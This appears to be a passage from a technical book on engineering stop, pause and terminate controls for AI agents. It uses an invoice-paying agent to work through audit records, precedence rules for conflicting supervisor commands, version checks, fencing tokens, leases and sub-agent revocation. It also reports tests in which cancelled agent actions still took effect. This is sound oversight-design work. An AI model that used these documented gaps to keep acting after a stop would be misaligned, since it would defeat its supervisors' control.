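*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that once a task involves more than one process, two neighbouring entries in a transcript are weak evidence that one led to the other. Readers may still assume that each record in a numbered list resulted from the one before.

Agents often make several calls at once. The invoice agent might request the supplier's bank details and the purchase order together. Both answers arrive within a millisecond of each other, and the recorder writes the bank details as event 52 and the purchase order as event 53. An investigator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent read the bank details, noticed something and then looked up the purchase order.

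The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues handles this with two fields. A single writer puts finished calls in a queue and gives each a number from a counter that only goes up. This number, stored in "logical_clock", shows only the order in which the recorder wrote the events. The researchers specify that it isn't a vector clock. An optional tag, "concurrency_group", marks calls that ran together. If events 52 and 53 have the same tag, the investigator knows that their order isn't meaningful.

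The tag is optional, so a missing tag may mean that the call ran alone or that the software never set one. Two events with different tags aren't necessarily cause and effect, so the record still needs a separate field for the cause. A slow call may finish long after later calls have started, and its number will then place it after them. Separate records for the start and end of each call would show the overlap.

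### Which times and numbers to store

The sample records of the 4,200-euro payment and Ana's pause contain a sequence number and one time, "written_at". That is enough when one machine does everything. With several machines, each record should contain the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| sequence | The number from the sequencer, with the term if the company uses Raft |
| occurred_at | The time on the source's clock, or null if unknown |
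| clock | Which machine's clock that was, and its largest likely error |
| received_at | When the component that wrote the record learned of the event |
| written_at | When that component wrote the record |
| caused_by | The identifier and fingerprint of the event that led to this one |
| concurrency_group | A shared tag for calls made together, or null for a call made alone |

Software should sort events by sequence number, never by timestamp. Vector clocks are worth adding only where machines must act without a common sequencer, because "caused_by" already records the links an investigator is most likely to need.

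The clock's error is the field developers are most likely to leave out, although NTP software usually reports an estimate. For the 6,000-euro payment, each server would list an error of 20 milliseconds. Together these exceed the 25 milliseconds between the timestamps, so the auditor can't conclude from the timestamps that Ana approved the payment after Ben had withdrawn the permission.

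## Resolving conflicting commands to one state

A sequencer numbers every command, but the order alone doesn't determine what the run should do next. If Ana's pause is number 871 and Ben's termination is number 872, the company could follow the earlier command, the later one, the stricter one or the one from the more senior person. It has to choose a rule in advance, because otherwise an auditor couldn't tell, even from an ordered trail, whether the agent was allowed to continue. The run controller applies that rule to one command at a time, in the sequencer's order. The result is the authoritative state, which every other component must treat as current.

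### States and commands

Besides running, paused and terminated, a run needs a fourth state, terminating. While a run is paused, the agent may not start new actions, but the harness keeps the transcript and the list of unpaid invoices so that the work can continue. A terminating run cannot resume, and the controller is carrying out a few closing steps, such as saving a copy of the transcript. After those steps the run is terminated, and no command can change its state.

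The terminating state exists because stopping takes time. Without it, the trail would show the run as over while software was still closing files or waiting for the bank's answer.

The table shows what each command does in each state.

| Current state | After pause | After resume | After terminate | Change without a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Paused | Running | Terminating | Terminated, when the work is done |
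| Paused | Paused | Running | Terminating | None |
| Terminating | Terminating | Terminating | Terminating | Terminated, when the closing steps end |
| Terminated | Terminated | Terminated | Terminated | None |

A run that finishes its invoices ends in the same state as one that Ben terminates, so the reason code has to distinguish the two.

This table is enough when commands arrive one at a time from people who know the current state, but not when two supervisors act at once or one of them is looking at a screen that shows an old state.

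### Four precedence rules

Suppose Ana pauses the run and Ben terminates it within the same second, and Ana is the more senior of the two. Four simple rules give these results:

| Rule | Pause arrives first | Termination arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| First command wins | Paused | Terminated |
| Last command wins | Terminated | Paused |
| Highest authority wins | Paused | Paused |
| Most restrictive wins | Terminated | Terminated |

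Under a "first command wins" or "last command wins" rule, a few milliseconds of network delay determine whether the run can ever continue. The first rule also needs a time limit, or Ana's pause would block every later termination. The second would require the controller to restore a terminated run, which may be impossible once the harness has deleted the run's working files.

"Highest authority wins" gives the same result whichever command arrives first, but only if the controller holds back Ben's termination command until it has confirmed that nobody more senior is about to disagree. Rank is also a poor guide to who is right. Ben works in IT security and may have seen that an intruder controls the agent, while Ana knows only that a supplier's bank details have changed. Anyone who steals a senior manager's login can also overrule everyone.

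A more flexible approach is to weigh instructions against each other. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, did this for software agents that controlled trucks and helicopters in a simulated disaster-relief operation. A human supervisor gave the agents standing instructions, each with a priority. When instructions conflicted, an agent scored each possible plan:

```
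score = total priority of the instructions the plan satisfies
      - total priority of the instructions the plan violates
```

This method could go badly wrong for the invoice agent. Suppose Ana's pause has priority 3, and two colleagues each send a resume with priority 2. Staying paused scores 3 − 4 = −1 and running scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the agent goes back to paying invoices. Two uninformed colleagues would outvote Ana, the only person who has seen the forged email. The method may be sensible for the kind of decision Myers and Morley had in mind, such as choosing between a truck and a helicopter.

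"Most restrictive wins" avoids this because one well-informed person is enough to stop the run. Myers and Morley mention earlier work by Lupu and Sloman that similarly preferred rules that forbid an action to rules that require or allow it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's permissions and recommends testing every combination of written rules, operating modes and automatic checks, where the strongest refusal should win each time. The design of Joshi's own harness required it to decide refusals before consulting its other checks. It didn't always do so, although no later check could turn a refusal into a permission.

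### Why the strictest command gives the same result in any order

The advantage of the most restrictive rule is easiest to see with numbers. Let running be 0, paused 1 and terminated 2. Each command then raises the state to at least a certain level:

```
pause:      state = max(state, 1)
terminate:  state = max(state, 2)

pause, then terminate:   max(max(0, 1), 2) = 2
terminate, then pause:   max(max(0, 2), 1) = 2
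```

The largest number in a list does not depend on the list's order or on repeated entries, so commands can arrive late, out of order or in duplicate and the run still ends in the same state. If a network fault separates two control servers for a minute, each can apply the commands it receives, and afterwards both can adopt the higher of their two states. The terminating state ranks between paused and terminated. A command can raise the run only as far as terminating, and the controller itself then moves it to terminated.

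Resume breaks this property because it has to lower the number. If an agent is running, a pause followed by a resume leaves it running, but a resume followed by a pause leaves it paused. Duplicates also become dangerous, because a second copy of Ben's resume restarts the agent if it arrives after Ana has paused the run again. Treating resume as "at least 0" doesn't help, since max(state, 0) never changes the state.

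It is better to keep the resume command and check it more strictly than the other commands. If the company abolished it and started a new run after every pause, the agent would lose its place in a batch of 300 invoices at each false alarm, and supervisors would soon hesitate to press pause.

### Two commands at version 41

The version number can provide that check. The control panel already attaches the version on the user's screen to each command, so the controller could refuse any command without the current version number. Programmers call this optimistic locking, a standard way to stop people from overwriting changes they haven't seen.

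Suppose the invoice run is at version 41 and running. Ana pauses it and Ben terminates it while both their screens show version 41.

1. Ana's pause arrives and names version 41, which is current. The controller pauses the run, which is now at version 42.
2. Ben's termination arrives and also names version 41. The run is at version 42, so the controller refuses the command as stale.

The run is now only paused, and anyone who sees version 42 can resume it. Ben thought an intruder was controlling the agent, and he may have closed his laptop before the refusal appeared. If his command had arrived a moment earlier, the run would have ended. Checking every command against the current version amounts to "first command wins".

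If the control panel automatically resent Ben's termination with the new version number, the version check would protect nothing, because the panel would resend the command whatever had changed in the meantime. The resent command could also fail again if another pause arrived just before it.

A version check is useful only where newer information could make a command wrong. Ben's reason for ending the run applies whether the agent is running or paused, so Ana's pause is no reason to refuse his command. An earlier pause is also no reason to refuse a later one from someone else. A resume does need the check, because the person sending it has judged that the reason for a particular pause is gone. If Ana has since paused the run for another reason, Ben's judgement doesn't apply to her pause.

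An authorised terminate or pause should therefore apply to any live run, meaning one that is running or paused, whatever version the sender had seen. A resume should have to name the current version. The complete rule is short:

```
check that the sender may issue this command; if not, refuse

terminate:
    running or paused         -> terminating, version + 1    accepted
    terminating or terminated -> no change                   accepted

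pause:
    running or paused         -> paused, version + 1         accepted
    terminating or terminated -> no change                   superseded

resume:
    terminating or terminated -> no change                   refused
    version named is old      -> no change                   refused
    paused                    -> running, version + 1        accepted
    running                   -> no change                   accepted
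```

Pausing a run that is already paused raises its version, even though its state is still "paused". Suppose a run is paused at version 41 after an alarm. Ben deals with the alarm and sends a resume command just as Ana notices a second problem and sends another pause command. If Ana's command arrives first, the run moves to version 42 and the controller rejects Ben's command because it specifies version 41. If her pause hadn't raised the version, Ben's command would have restarted the agent despite a warning he had never seen.

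If Ben's resume arrives first, the agent starts at version 42 and Ana's pause stops it at version 43. The run ends paused in both orders, but in this one the agent works briefly between the two commands and could start a payment.

The same reasoning applies to any group of commands from supervisors who had all seen the current version. If any supervisor terminates the run, it ends. Otherwise, if any supervisor pauses it, it is paused. It runs only if nobody asked for anything stricter. This rule does not apply to commands based on different versions. If Ana pauses the run, sees version 42 on her screen and then resumes it, her second command should undo her first.

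The controller has to check the state's version, not just its name. Suppose Ben's screen shows a pause at version 42. Someone else resumes the run, making it version 43, and Ana pauses it again at version 44. Ben now presses resume. If the controller checked only whether the run was paused, it would accept his command and undo Ana's new pause. Comparing versions lets it refuse the command, because 42 does not match 44.

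This also settles the dispute over the 4,200-euro payment, where Ana sent a pause at about the same time as Ben sent a resume from an out-of-date screen. The controller would refuse Ben's resume whichever command came first, and the agent wouldn't be allowed to start the payment once Ana's pause took effect.

### Recording every command

Each command record has one of three outcomes. "Accepted" means the sender was entitled to give the command, and either the controller applied it or the run was already in the requested state. "Superseded" means the sender was entitled to give the command, but a stricter one had already taken effect. "Refused" means the command failed a check, and a code gives the reason.

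The following example shows all three by returning to version 41 and adding two late commands. Before the alarm, the agent asked Ana to approve a payment of 6,000 euros, in request ar-318. Ana pauses the run and phones the supplier, and Ben terminates the run. Ana's control panel loses its connection before it shows the termination, so when she hangs up, it still shows a paused run at version 42 with the request waiting. She presses resume and approves the payment. The records below omit fields that don't affect the outcome, such as the fingerprints.

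```json
[
  {"sequence": 871, "actor": "ana", "action": "run.pause",
   "version_on_screen": 41, "outcome": "accepted", "code": null,
   "from": "running", "to": "paused", "version": 42},

  {"sequence": 872, "actor": "ben", "action": "run.terminate",
   "version_on_screen": 41, "outcome": "accepted", "code": null,
   "from": "paused", "to": "terminating", "version": 43,
   "requests_withdrawn": ["ar-318"]},

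  {"sequence": 873, "actor": "run-controller", "action": "run.close",
   "version_on_screen": null, "outcome": "accepted", "code": null,
   "from": "terminating", "to": "terminated", "version": 44},

  {"sequence": 874, "actor": "ana", "action": "run.resume",
   "version_on_screen": 42, "outcome": "refused", "code": "RUN_ENDED",
   "from": "terminated", "to": "terminated", "version": 44},

  {"sequence": 875, "actor": "ana", "action": "payment.approve",
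   "version_on_screen": 42, "outcome": "refused",
   "code": "REQUEST_WITHDRAWN", "request": "ar-318",
   "from": "terminated", "to": "terminated", "version": 44}
]
```

If Ben's termination had arrived before Ana's pause, the outcomes would differ in only one place.

| Event | Pause arrives first | Termination arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana pauses, having seen version 41 | Accepted, version 42 | Superseded |
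| Ben terminates, having seen version 41 | Accepted, version 43 | Accepted, version 42 |
| The controller finishes the closing steps | Terminated, version 44 | Terminated, version 43 |
| Ana resumes | Refused | Refused |
| Ana approves the payment | Refused | Refused |

The controller sets each outcome once, when it writes the record. Record 871 therefore remains "accepted" even though Ben's termination overrode the pause a moment later. Relabeling it would break the hash chain and is unnecessary, because record 872 shows the run moving from paused to terminating.

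Commands that changed nothing are also worth saving as evidence. If a fraudulent payment left the account that morning, a superseded pause shows when Ana tried to stop the run. A refused resume with an old version number points to a control panel that isn't updating, and fifty such refusals in one night may point to a stolen login.

Those conclusions depend on what the record contains. AgentSessionManager, an open-source library for controlling agent runs, keeps a history of commands for each run. Each entry contains the command, the time and the result, which may be an error. It has no field for who sent the command, why, or which version they had seen. An auditor could find a refused resume in this history but couldn't tell whether Ana or Ben had sent it.

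The supervisor also needs to see the outcome. Ana can see what happened if the message reads "Superseded: Ben terminated this run at 10:42", but a plain "success" would make her think she could resume the run later.

### Approvals that arrive too late

An approval request can stay on screen long after its run has been paused or ended. Joshi lists this among the ways a stop can fail, because a late click on "allow" may still carry out the step. To prevent this, the controller should withdraw every open request when it terminates the run, as in record 872, and refuse any later answer.

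The record should also distinguish a withdrawn request from a denied one. Joshi describes stops after which the harness sent the model a false message that a person had denied the request. In the audit trail, the same mistake would make it look as if Ana had examined and rejected the 6,000-euro payment. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), a security framework for AI assistants, returns one kind of error to the agent's software when a human denies a request and another when somebody stops the agent before the request is answered.

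A pause shouldn't cancel the payment, because it may still be wanted. If Ana approves the payment while the run is paused, the controller can store her answer, but her approval shouldn't restart the agent. In *Research-Native by Construction*, a 2026 design for scientific agents, an answer that the software doesn't accept leaves the run paused. Once the run is properly resumed, the controller should check the payment again, since the policy may have changed. *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, rechecks a suspended action against the current policy and state when an approval arrives. If it can't produce a valid record of the decision, it treats the action as denied.

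Mistakes of this kind appear only when two events nearly coincide, so a single successful test proves little. Joshi recommends testing a stop while an approval request is open thirty times, and comparing events by sequence number because two can have the same millisecond timestamp. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause remains unknown. The precedence rule is easier to test because four commands can arrive in only 24 orders. A program can try them all and check that commands sent from the same version always lead to the same state.

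### How other systems handle competing commands

Engineers had to resolve conflicting commands long before AI agents existed. POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems published by the Open Group, defines signals that stop, continue or kill a program. Kubernetes' *API Overview* documents a system that runs software across many machines and gives every object a version. Workflow engines such as Temporal keep long tasks going through crashes, and Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume* describes an agent framework that can run on several such engines. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers emergency stops on industrial machines.

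| System | If a resume or start command competes with a pause or stop | If a final stop competes with a pause | After a final stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSIX signals | The later signal wins | The kill wins in either order | The program has ended |
| Kubernetes objects | The later update can fail as stale | The same rule for any two updates | Not applicable |
| Helix Agents | Resume works only on a run that is stopped but resumable | Not specified | No ordinary resume, but other ways back |
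| ISO 13850 | No start command works until a person resets the stop | The emergency stop overrides other functions | A reset, then a separate start |
| enclawed | No version check described | Stop is final | No way back |
| AgentSessionManager | No version check described | Cancel is final | Refuses to resume |

POSIX signal handling is close to the rule for Ana and Ben. A kill signal ends a program even if another signal has already stopped it, so "stop" and "kill" lead to the same result in either order. But a continue signal cancels any stop signal still waiting for delivery, and vice versa. A late "continue" can therefore undo a stop that its sender didn't know about. The version check prevents this error.

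The standard also shows why the controller, not the agent, should write the record of a termination. A program can normally find out which process and user sent it a signal. But it can't intercept a kill signal, so it can't log who killed it or clean up.

Kubernetes uses versions in the way that failed for Ben. If two programs read the same object and both try to change it, the system can reject the change based on the older reading, as Codemia's *kubernetes resource versioning* explains. This works well between programs because the one whose change was rejected can read the object again and retry or take another action within milliseconds, whereas Ben may not look at his screen again for an hour.

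Helix Agents treats stopping and resuming differently, much as the rule above does. It saves an interrupt request permanently, and the run stops at its next safe point. Earlier versions could reject an interrupt if it reached a machine other than the one handling the run. A resume has to change the run's status in a single step, and if two calls compete, one succeeds and the other gets an error for acting on stale state. But the documented resume command doesn't include the version on the person's screen, so it would accept Ben's resume even if the run had been paused again for a reason he hadn't seen.

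Runs can also leave some of the framework's final states. Its documentation describes an abort as permanent, but a separate retry command can return a failed run to work, and a user can restart a completed or failed run from an earlier saved point. Recovering work is useful, but for an audit trail the recovered work should be a new run with its own identifier and a link to the old one. Otherwise an auditor could find payments dated after a run's termination and not know whether the agent had ignored the termination.

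ISO 13850 separates resetting an emergency stop from restarting the machine, whereas a resume button does both at once. The stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and someone must then give a separate command to start the machine. After a pause for a suspected intrusion, a company could similarly have Ben confirm that the agent is safe before Ana decides whether to restart the payments. The standard also implies that a pause shouldn't expire on its own, because the timer could run out before Ana has reached the supplier.

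In enclawed, a stopped, completed or failed session can't resume, and the controller can write every change of state to a hash-chained log. The log queues its entries so that those from two simultaneous commands can't both link to the same previous record, which would split the chain in two. The framework has no terminating state, so someone reading the log can't tell whether a run is still shutting down or has finished.

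### Where agent standards are silent

The proposals for agent records mostly cover what to write down after a decision and give little help when two decisions conflict. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) goes further than Sharif's draft or the AIMS list. This Internet-Draft, which expired in November 2026, requires a signed summary at the end of every session. The summary lists each change of state with the old state, the new state, the action and the time, and has a specific code for a session that ended because somebody decided to terminate it. However, it doesn't include a version number, and it contains only the final decision for each escalation to a human. If Ana's pause lost to Ben's termination, a reader would have to look for the pause in the full event log.

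*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six ways to intervene in an agent's work: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. It doesn't include terminate. A company that adopts any of these proposals will still need to find or write a precedence rule, and it should version that rule like any other policy.

### When termination does more harm than a pause

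Ending a run is sometimes less safe than pausing it, contrary to the assumption behind the most restrictive rule. Suppose the agent is paying an American supplier and has bought the dollars but not yet sent them. If Ben ends the run then, the company is left with currency it doesn't need and a supplier it hasn't paid. In an example from Myers and Morley, a supervisor cancels an agent's task after the agent's truck has picked up emergency supplies, which somebody still has to take to a depot.

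They point out that restoring a saved state doesn't solve this, because an agent's actions change the world in ways that software can't reverse. Each task needs its own steps for getting from a half-finished state to a safe one. Myers and Morley wrote theirs by hand, which was practical because each task had fewer than five parts. Nobody can do that for every sequence of actions a language model might choose. For the invoice agent, a sensible default is to start nothing new, list what is unfinished and give the list to Ana.

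The terminating state exists for these closing steps. The controller should carry them out from a fixed list, without consulting the model, because an intruder may be steering the model. The list shouldn't include finishing the current task. Myers and Morley's agents didn't interrupt tasks that were nearly complete, which makes sense for a truck close to its destination but not for a payment to a fraudster, where a stop matters most just before completion.

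ISO 13850 sets similar rules for machines. An emergency stop must not create new hazards or disable other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It may follow a planned shutdown sequence instead of cutting the power at once. For an agent, this means termination should leave the logger and the fraud monitor running.

Termination can also destroy evidence. The harness may delete the agent's temporary files, or data held only in memory may be lost. In enclawed, for example, a sudden shutdown could erase the memory buffer that holds the information needed to undo recent actions. The controller should therefore save a snapshot of the transcript, the working files and any such buffer.

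*Research-Native by Construction* describes a system that saves the conversation and files before it announces a pause, so a crash during the wait loses nothing. In a termination, the controller should block new actions before taking the snapshot, because copying many files could take minutes and the agent shouldn't be able to make payments during that time. The snapshot also needs a time limit. If it fails or times out, the controller should record the failure and end the run anyway. Otherwise, a full disk could keep a dangerous agent running.

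There is still a good case for letting a pause beat a termination, because a supervisor can terminate a paused run later but nobody can revive a terminated one. This would be the better rule if Ben were certain to see a message asking him to confirm. But he may not see it, and someone who doesn't know about his warning could then resume the run. A termination with closing steps and a snapshot blocks new actions as quickly as a pause would. If Ben was wrong, Ana can start a new run from the saved list of unpaid invoices, with some delay and a fresh set of approvals.

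This reasoning fails for agents whose work is dangerous to abandon, such as an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records between databases. ISO 13850 excludes machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. For such an agent, the company may need a different scale, with "hand control to an engineer" at the top instead of "terminated". The controller can still take the maximum, but the company has to decide the order of the states before the run starts.

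### Preventing abuse of the stop commands

The controller checks the sender's authority before it considers precedence, and it refuses a termination from anyone without permission to terminate. If the strictest command always won, a junior employee could overrule the finance director by pressing terminate, and an intruder with one stolen password could halt every payment the company makes.

Each of the three commands can have its own permissions. ISO 13850 requires that a person can trigger an emergency stop with a single action and without weighing the consequences. Pause is the best emergency stop for the invoice agent, because a mistaken pause only delays the work. The company could let everyone in the accounts department pause the agent, but let only a few people, such as Ana and Ben, terminate or resume it. A monitoring program could have permission to pause but not to resume, so that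 an attacker who manipulated it could stop the work but not restart it.

Making abuse visible also helps. Sato's draft requires a high-severity alert to the designated auditors whenever somebody decides to terminate a session. An employee who ended runs out of spite would have to do it under their own name, with the auditors notified, and couldn't use the terminate command to remove auditors from the alert list.

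The version check on resume also lets someone keep a run paused indefinitely. Every pause raises the version, so a person who sent a pause each second could make Ana's resume out of date before it arrived. Changing the precedence rule to prevent this would weaken the protection against real alarms. It is simpler to withdraw that person's permission to pause, since the trail already records who sent the repeated pauses.

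## Making a recorded stop take effect

Once the run controller has accepted Ben's termination, the trail correctly shows that the run is ending. But the 4,200-euro payment may already be on its way to the bank, and updating the run's state in the company's database doesn't stop it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that pausing or cancelling a run did not reliably prevent its external effects.

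Joshi found the same gap in a different harness. In all three trials, an interrupt sent during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work about 30 seconds later, and the harness then exited with a success code. An audit trail based on that harness's messages would list the action as aborted although it took effect.

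### Four moments of a stop

The trail should therefore record four separate times for every stop:

- **Command received:** the controller gets the command.
- **Command accepted:** the controller has checked the command and changed the run's state.
- **Agent confirmed stopped:** the harness and every program it started have ended, or are idle in the case of a pause, and a component other than the agent confirms this.
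- **Last outward effect settled:** every request that left before the stop has a known final outcome.

In the timeline below, the harness sends the payment for invoice 7731 just before Ben terminates the run. Assume that all the clocks agree.

| Time | Event | Moment | Since receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:41:58.600 | The harness sends the 4,200-euro request to the bank | | |
| 10:42:00.120 | The controller gets Ben's command | Command received | 0 s |
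| 10:42:00.135 | The controller moves the run to terminating | Command accepted | 0.015 s |
| 10:42:00.180 | The company's payment gateway begins refusing the run's requests | | 0.060 s |
| 10:42:00.900 | The gateway refuses a request to pay invoice 7732 | | 0.780 s |
| 10:42:03.400 | The operating system reports that the run's last process has ended | Agent confirmed stopped | 3.280 s |
| 10:42:47.250 | The bank confirms that it paid invoice 7731, and no other request is open | Last outward effect settled | 47.130 s |

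The time to stop was 47.130 seconds, from 10:42:00.120 to 10:42:47.250. A vendor could describe the same stop as taking 15 milliseconds by counting only until the command was accepted, so a quoted stopping time means little unless the vendor states which event ends the measurement. Ben was too late to stop the payment of invoice 7731, but he prevented the payment of 7732.

The run can stay in the terminating state for a minute while the controller waits for the bank, but some payments take days to settle. After a fixed time limit, the controller should move the run to terminated and list the payment as open. The run's closing record then fixes the number of records in its trail, so the bank's later answer should go in a separate follow-up trail that links back to the run.

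The law rarely specifies which of these moments counts. The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that contracts fill part of this gap. The document that revokes an agent's authority would also determine the legal standing of what the agent did before and after. If the company's contract with its payment provider ends the agent's authority when the provider receives notice, the company needs a signed acknowledgement from the provider, because a record of Ben pressing a button doesn't prove when the notice arrived.

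### Asking a program to stop, and forcing it

Workflow engines usually offer two ways to end a task. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes cancellation as a request that the program can act on, for instance by releasing what it has reserved before it ends. Termination closes the task immediately, without letting the program clean up. Cancellation reaches a long-running step only when that step sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working, so a step that never sends one runs to the end even after a cancellation request.

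*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across many machines, measures the effect of these checks. The test program made twelve changes in a row, and the researchers requested cancellation after the third. When the program checked for cancellation before each change, it always stopped after three. Without the checks it made all twelve, eight or nine of them after the system had responded to the cancellation request. The checks cut the average time between that response and the end of the program from about 1.9 seconds to between 0.6 and 0.7. There were only six pairs of runs under each of two pricing schemes, and the researchers didn't measure the overhead of the checks in runs that nobody cancels. Joshi recommends checking before every tool call and every request to the model, because a tool can still run after a cancellation if the harness checks only once per step.

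A positive response to a cancellation request is weak evidence that the work has stopped. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets the receiver ignore the request. *Airlock* (2026) quotes the protocol's wording that the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

Forced termination may close the record and leave the work running. According to an answer to *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?* in Temporal's user forum, the server doesn't notify the machines doing the work, so tasks already running continue. Microsoft warns that termination requests in its Durable Functions service first wait in a queue, and that individual steps and sub-tasks still run to completion. A "Terminated" entry in either system's history therefore doesn't prove that the last payment request was sent or failed.

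Pausing has the same weakness. Under Temporal's *Workflow Pause*, no new steps start, but steps already under way continue. The engine doesn't show when they have all finished, so the harness has to count its own open calls. A cancellation sent during a pause enters the history at once but waits until someone lifts the pause, so an auditor could find a cancellation recorded days before it took effect. Deadlines also keep running during a pause, so a resumed agent may act on several expired ones at once. According to Temporal's *Activity Operations*, pausing a single step leaves no entry in the history, so the control panel would have to record that command itself.

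Makers of industrial machines have standard names for these differences. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three types of stop in IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The agent equivalents in the table are only analogies.

| Category | On a machine | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | Kill the processes and withdraw all permissions at once |
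| 1 | Stop in a controlled way, then cut the power | Block new payments, carry out the closing steps, then kill what is left |
| 2 | Stop in a controlled way and keep the power on | Pause, with the processes and permissions still in place |

*Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, says that a category 2 stop may not serve as a shutdown in the event of danger. A paused agent that can still pay is like a stopped robot whose motors still have power. If the company uses pause as its emergency stop, the pause should also suspend the agent's permission to pay until an accepted resume restores it.

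Killing the harness doesn't recall requests it has already sent, such as a payment, and it may destroy the only component waiting for the bank's answer. For most terminations, the controller should block new payments immediately, give the programs about five seconds to finish cleanly, and then kill any that are still running.

### Refusing outdated requests

To block payments, the company needs a component that can refuse a request even if the harness is faulty or frozen. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains the standard method, which uses numbers called fencing tokens, with an example of two programs that share a file. One program gets temporary permission, numbered 33, to change the file and then freezes. Its permission expires, and the other program gets permission number 34 and saves its changes. When the first program resumes and sends its change with number 33,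 the storage service refuses it because it has already processed a change numbered 34.

Google's lock service, Chubby, works similarly. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) explains that an existing file server needs only one extra number in each request and one extra check.

The run's version number can serve as the token, since it rises whenever the run's state changes. But there is a catch when a run ends. In Kleppmann's example, the storage service learns about number 34 from the next program's request. A terminated run has no successor, so no request with a higher number would ever arrive, and the gateway would go on accepting the old one. The controller therefore has to send the new number to the gateway itself:

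```
new version n from the controller:   current = max(current, n); acknowledge
payment request with version t:      if t < current: record it and refuse
                                     otherwise: record it and send it to the bank
```

The gateway must finish handling each message before it takes the next. It then either sends each requested payment before the new version arrives or refuses the request, and its acknowledgement marks the boundary. The auditor only has to follow up the payments sent before that acknowledgement.

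The bank won't check the company's version numbers, so the gateway must sit in front of the bank and be the only component with the bank credential. The gateway can't affect a request it has already passed on, which is why invoice 7731 went through.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested whether an action that an agent scheduled before a stop could still take effect afterward. When they cancelled the task, the late action still went through in both trials. It also went through when they withdrew the agent's authority centrally without a check where the action took effect. With that check in place, the late action failed in both trials, after a restart, and when an outdated process tried again. The tests show that the logic works, but they used no real outside service, so they don't show how often late actions occur in practice.

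### Permissions that expire

The gateway can't refuse old requests if a network fault prevents the controller from sending it the new version. The company can limit the damage by giving the harness a lease, which is a permission that expires unless the controller renews it. A harness that loses contact with the controller then loses its permission to pay when the lease expires.

Chubby extends such a lease by 12 seconds at a time by default. Each program keeps its own cautious estimate of when its lease runs out. If that time passes without a renewal, the program can't tell whether it still has the lease, which Burrows calls "jeopardy". Chubby warns the program so it can suspend its work, and gives it 45 more seconds by default to re-establish contact before treating the lease as lost. An invoice agent in jeopardy should likewise not start any payments, and the harness should record when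 the uncertainty began and ended.

If a permission lasts 30 seconds, a harness cut off from the controller just after a renewal could keep paying invoices for up to 30 seconds. A shorter permission reduces that time, but it also lets a brief controller failure stop every agent. A short permission is better for invoices because a brief halt does little harm.

The gateway has to check the expiry time when a request arrives, using its own clock. The harness's check of its own permission isn't enough, because the computer may freeze between the check and the request, or the network may be slow. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. With a 90-second delay, a payment request sent 29 seconds after a renewal would arrive 119 seconds after it, long past the 30-second limit.

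Some services can't make this check. For those, Chubby waits up to a minute after losing contact with a program before it gives the lock to another one. Burrows calls this imperfect, and a request delayed by 90 seconds could still arrive after another program has taken the lock. A company that pays through such a service should ask it about outstanding requests before starting a replacement run.

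### Sub-agents and scheduled work

By the time Ben terminates the run, the agent may have passed jobs to the payment provider's agent, scheduled a payment for Friday or started a script that runs on its own. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with test environments for agents, recommends recording all work that each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. The controller can then use this record to stop each item.

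The order of shutdown steps can matter. *Safe AI Evaluation* gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would trigger that task, so the controller has to disable the program first. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that revoking an agent's credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This doesn't require the sub-agents to cooperate, but it doesn't reach jobs that another system has already accepted. In an example from Zhu and Wang, the controller gets a successful response to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process end. However, a queue elsewhere had accepted a message from the agent before the cancellation, and a remote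 worker can still act on it.

Shared sub-agents are another difficulty. Suppose the provider's payment agent works for both Ana's department and payroll, each under its own grant. If the controller stopped everything below the invoice agent, salaries would go unpaid. If it stopped only agents on the company's own machines, it would miss the provider's agent entirely. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing one link in the chain of delegation and calculating who loses authority as a result:

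```
agents to stop = agents with authority before the link is withdrawn
                 minus agents that still have authority without it
```

The payment agent isn't on the list because it keeps its authority through payroll's grant. Zhu and Wang add the condition that the agent mustn't finish the invoice jobs on payroll's authority. Each job therefore needs to name the grant it depends on, and moving a job to a different grant needs its own record.

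The controller also can't treat empty queues as proof that all work has stopped, because a job may be in transit between two of them. Zhu and Wang's protocol matches what each system sent with what the other received. If the company's log shows 14 jobs sent to the provider and the provider can account for only 13, one job is missing and the stop remains unconfirmed.

### Resuming without paying twice

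After a pause, the harness has to know which steps are complete. Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) describes how the company's engine saves each completed step in a journal and skips those steps when the task resumes. The dangerous case is a payment request that was sent before the pause but has no result in the journal. The harness should first ask the bank whether the payment went through, and reuse the original idempotency key if it has to send the request again.

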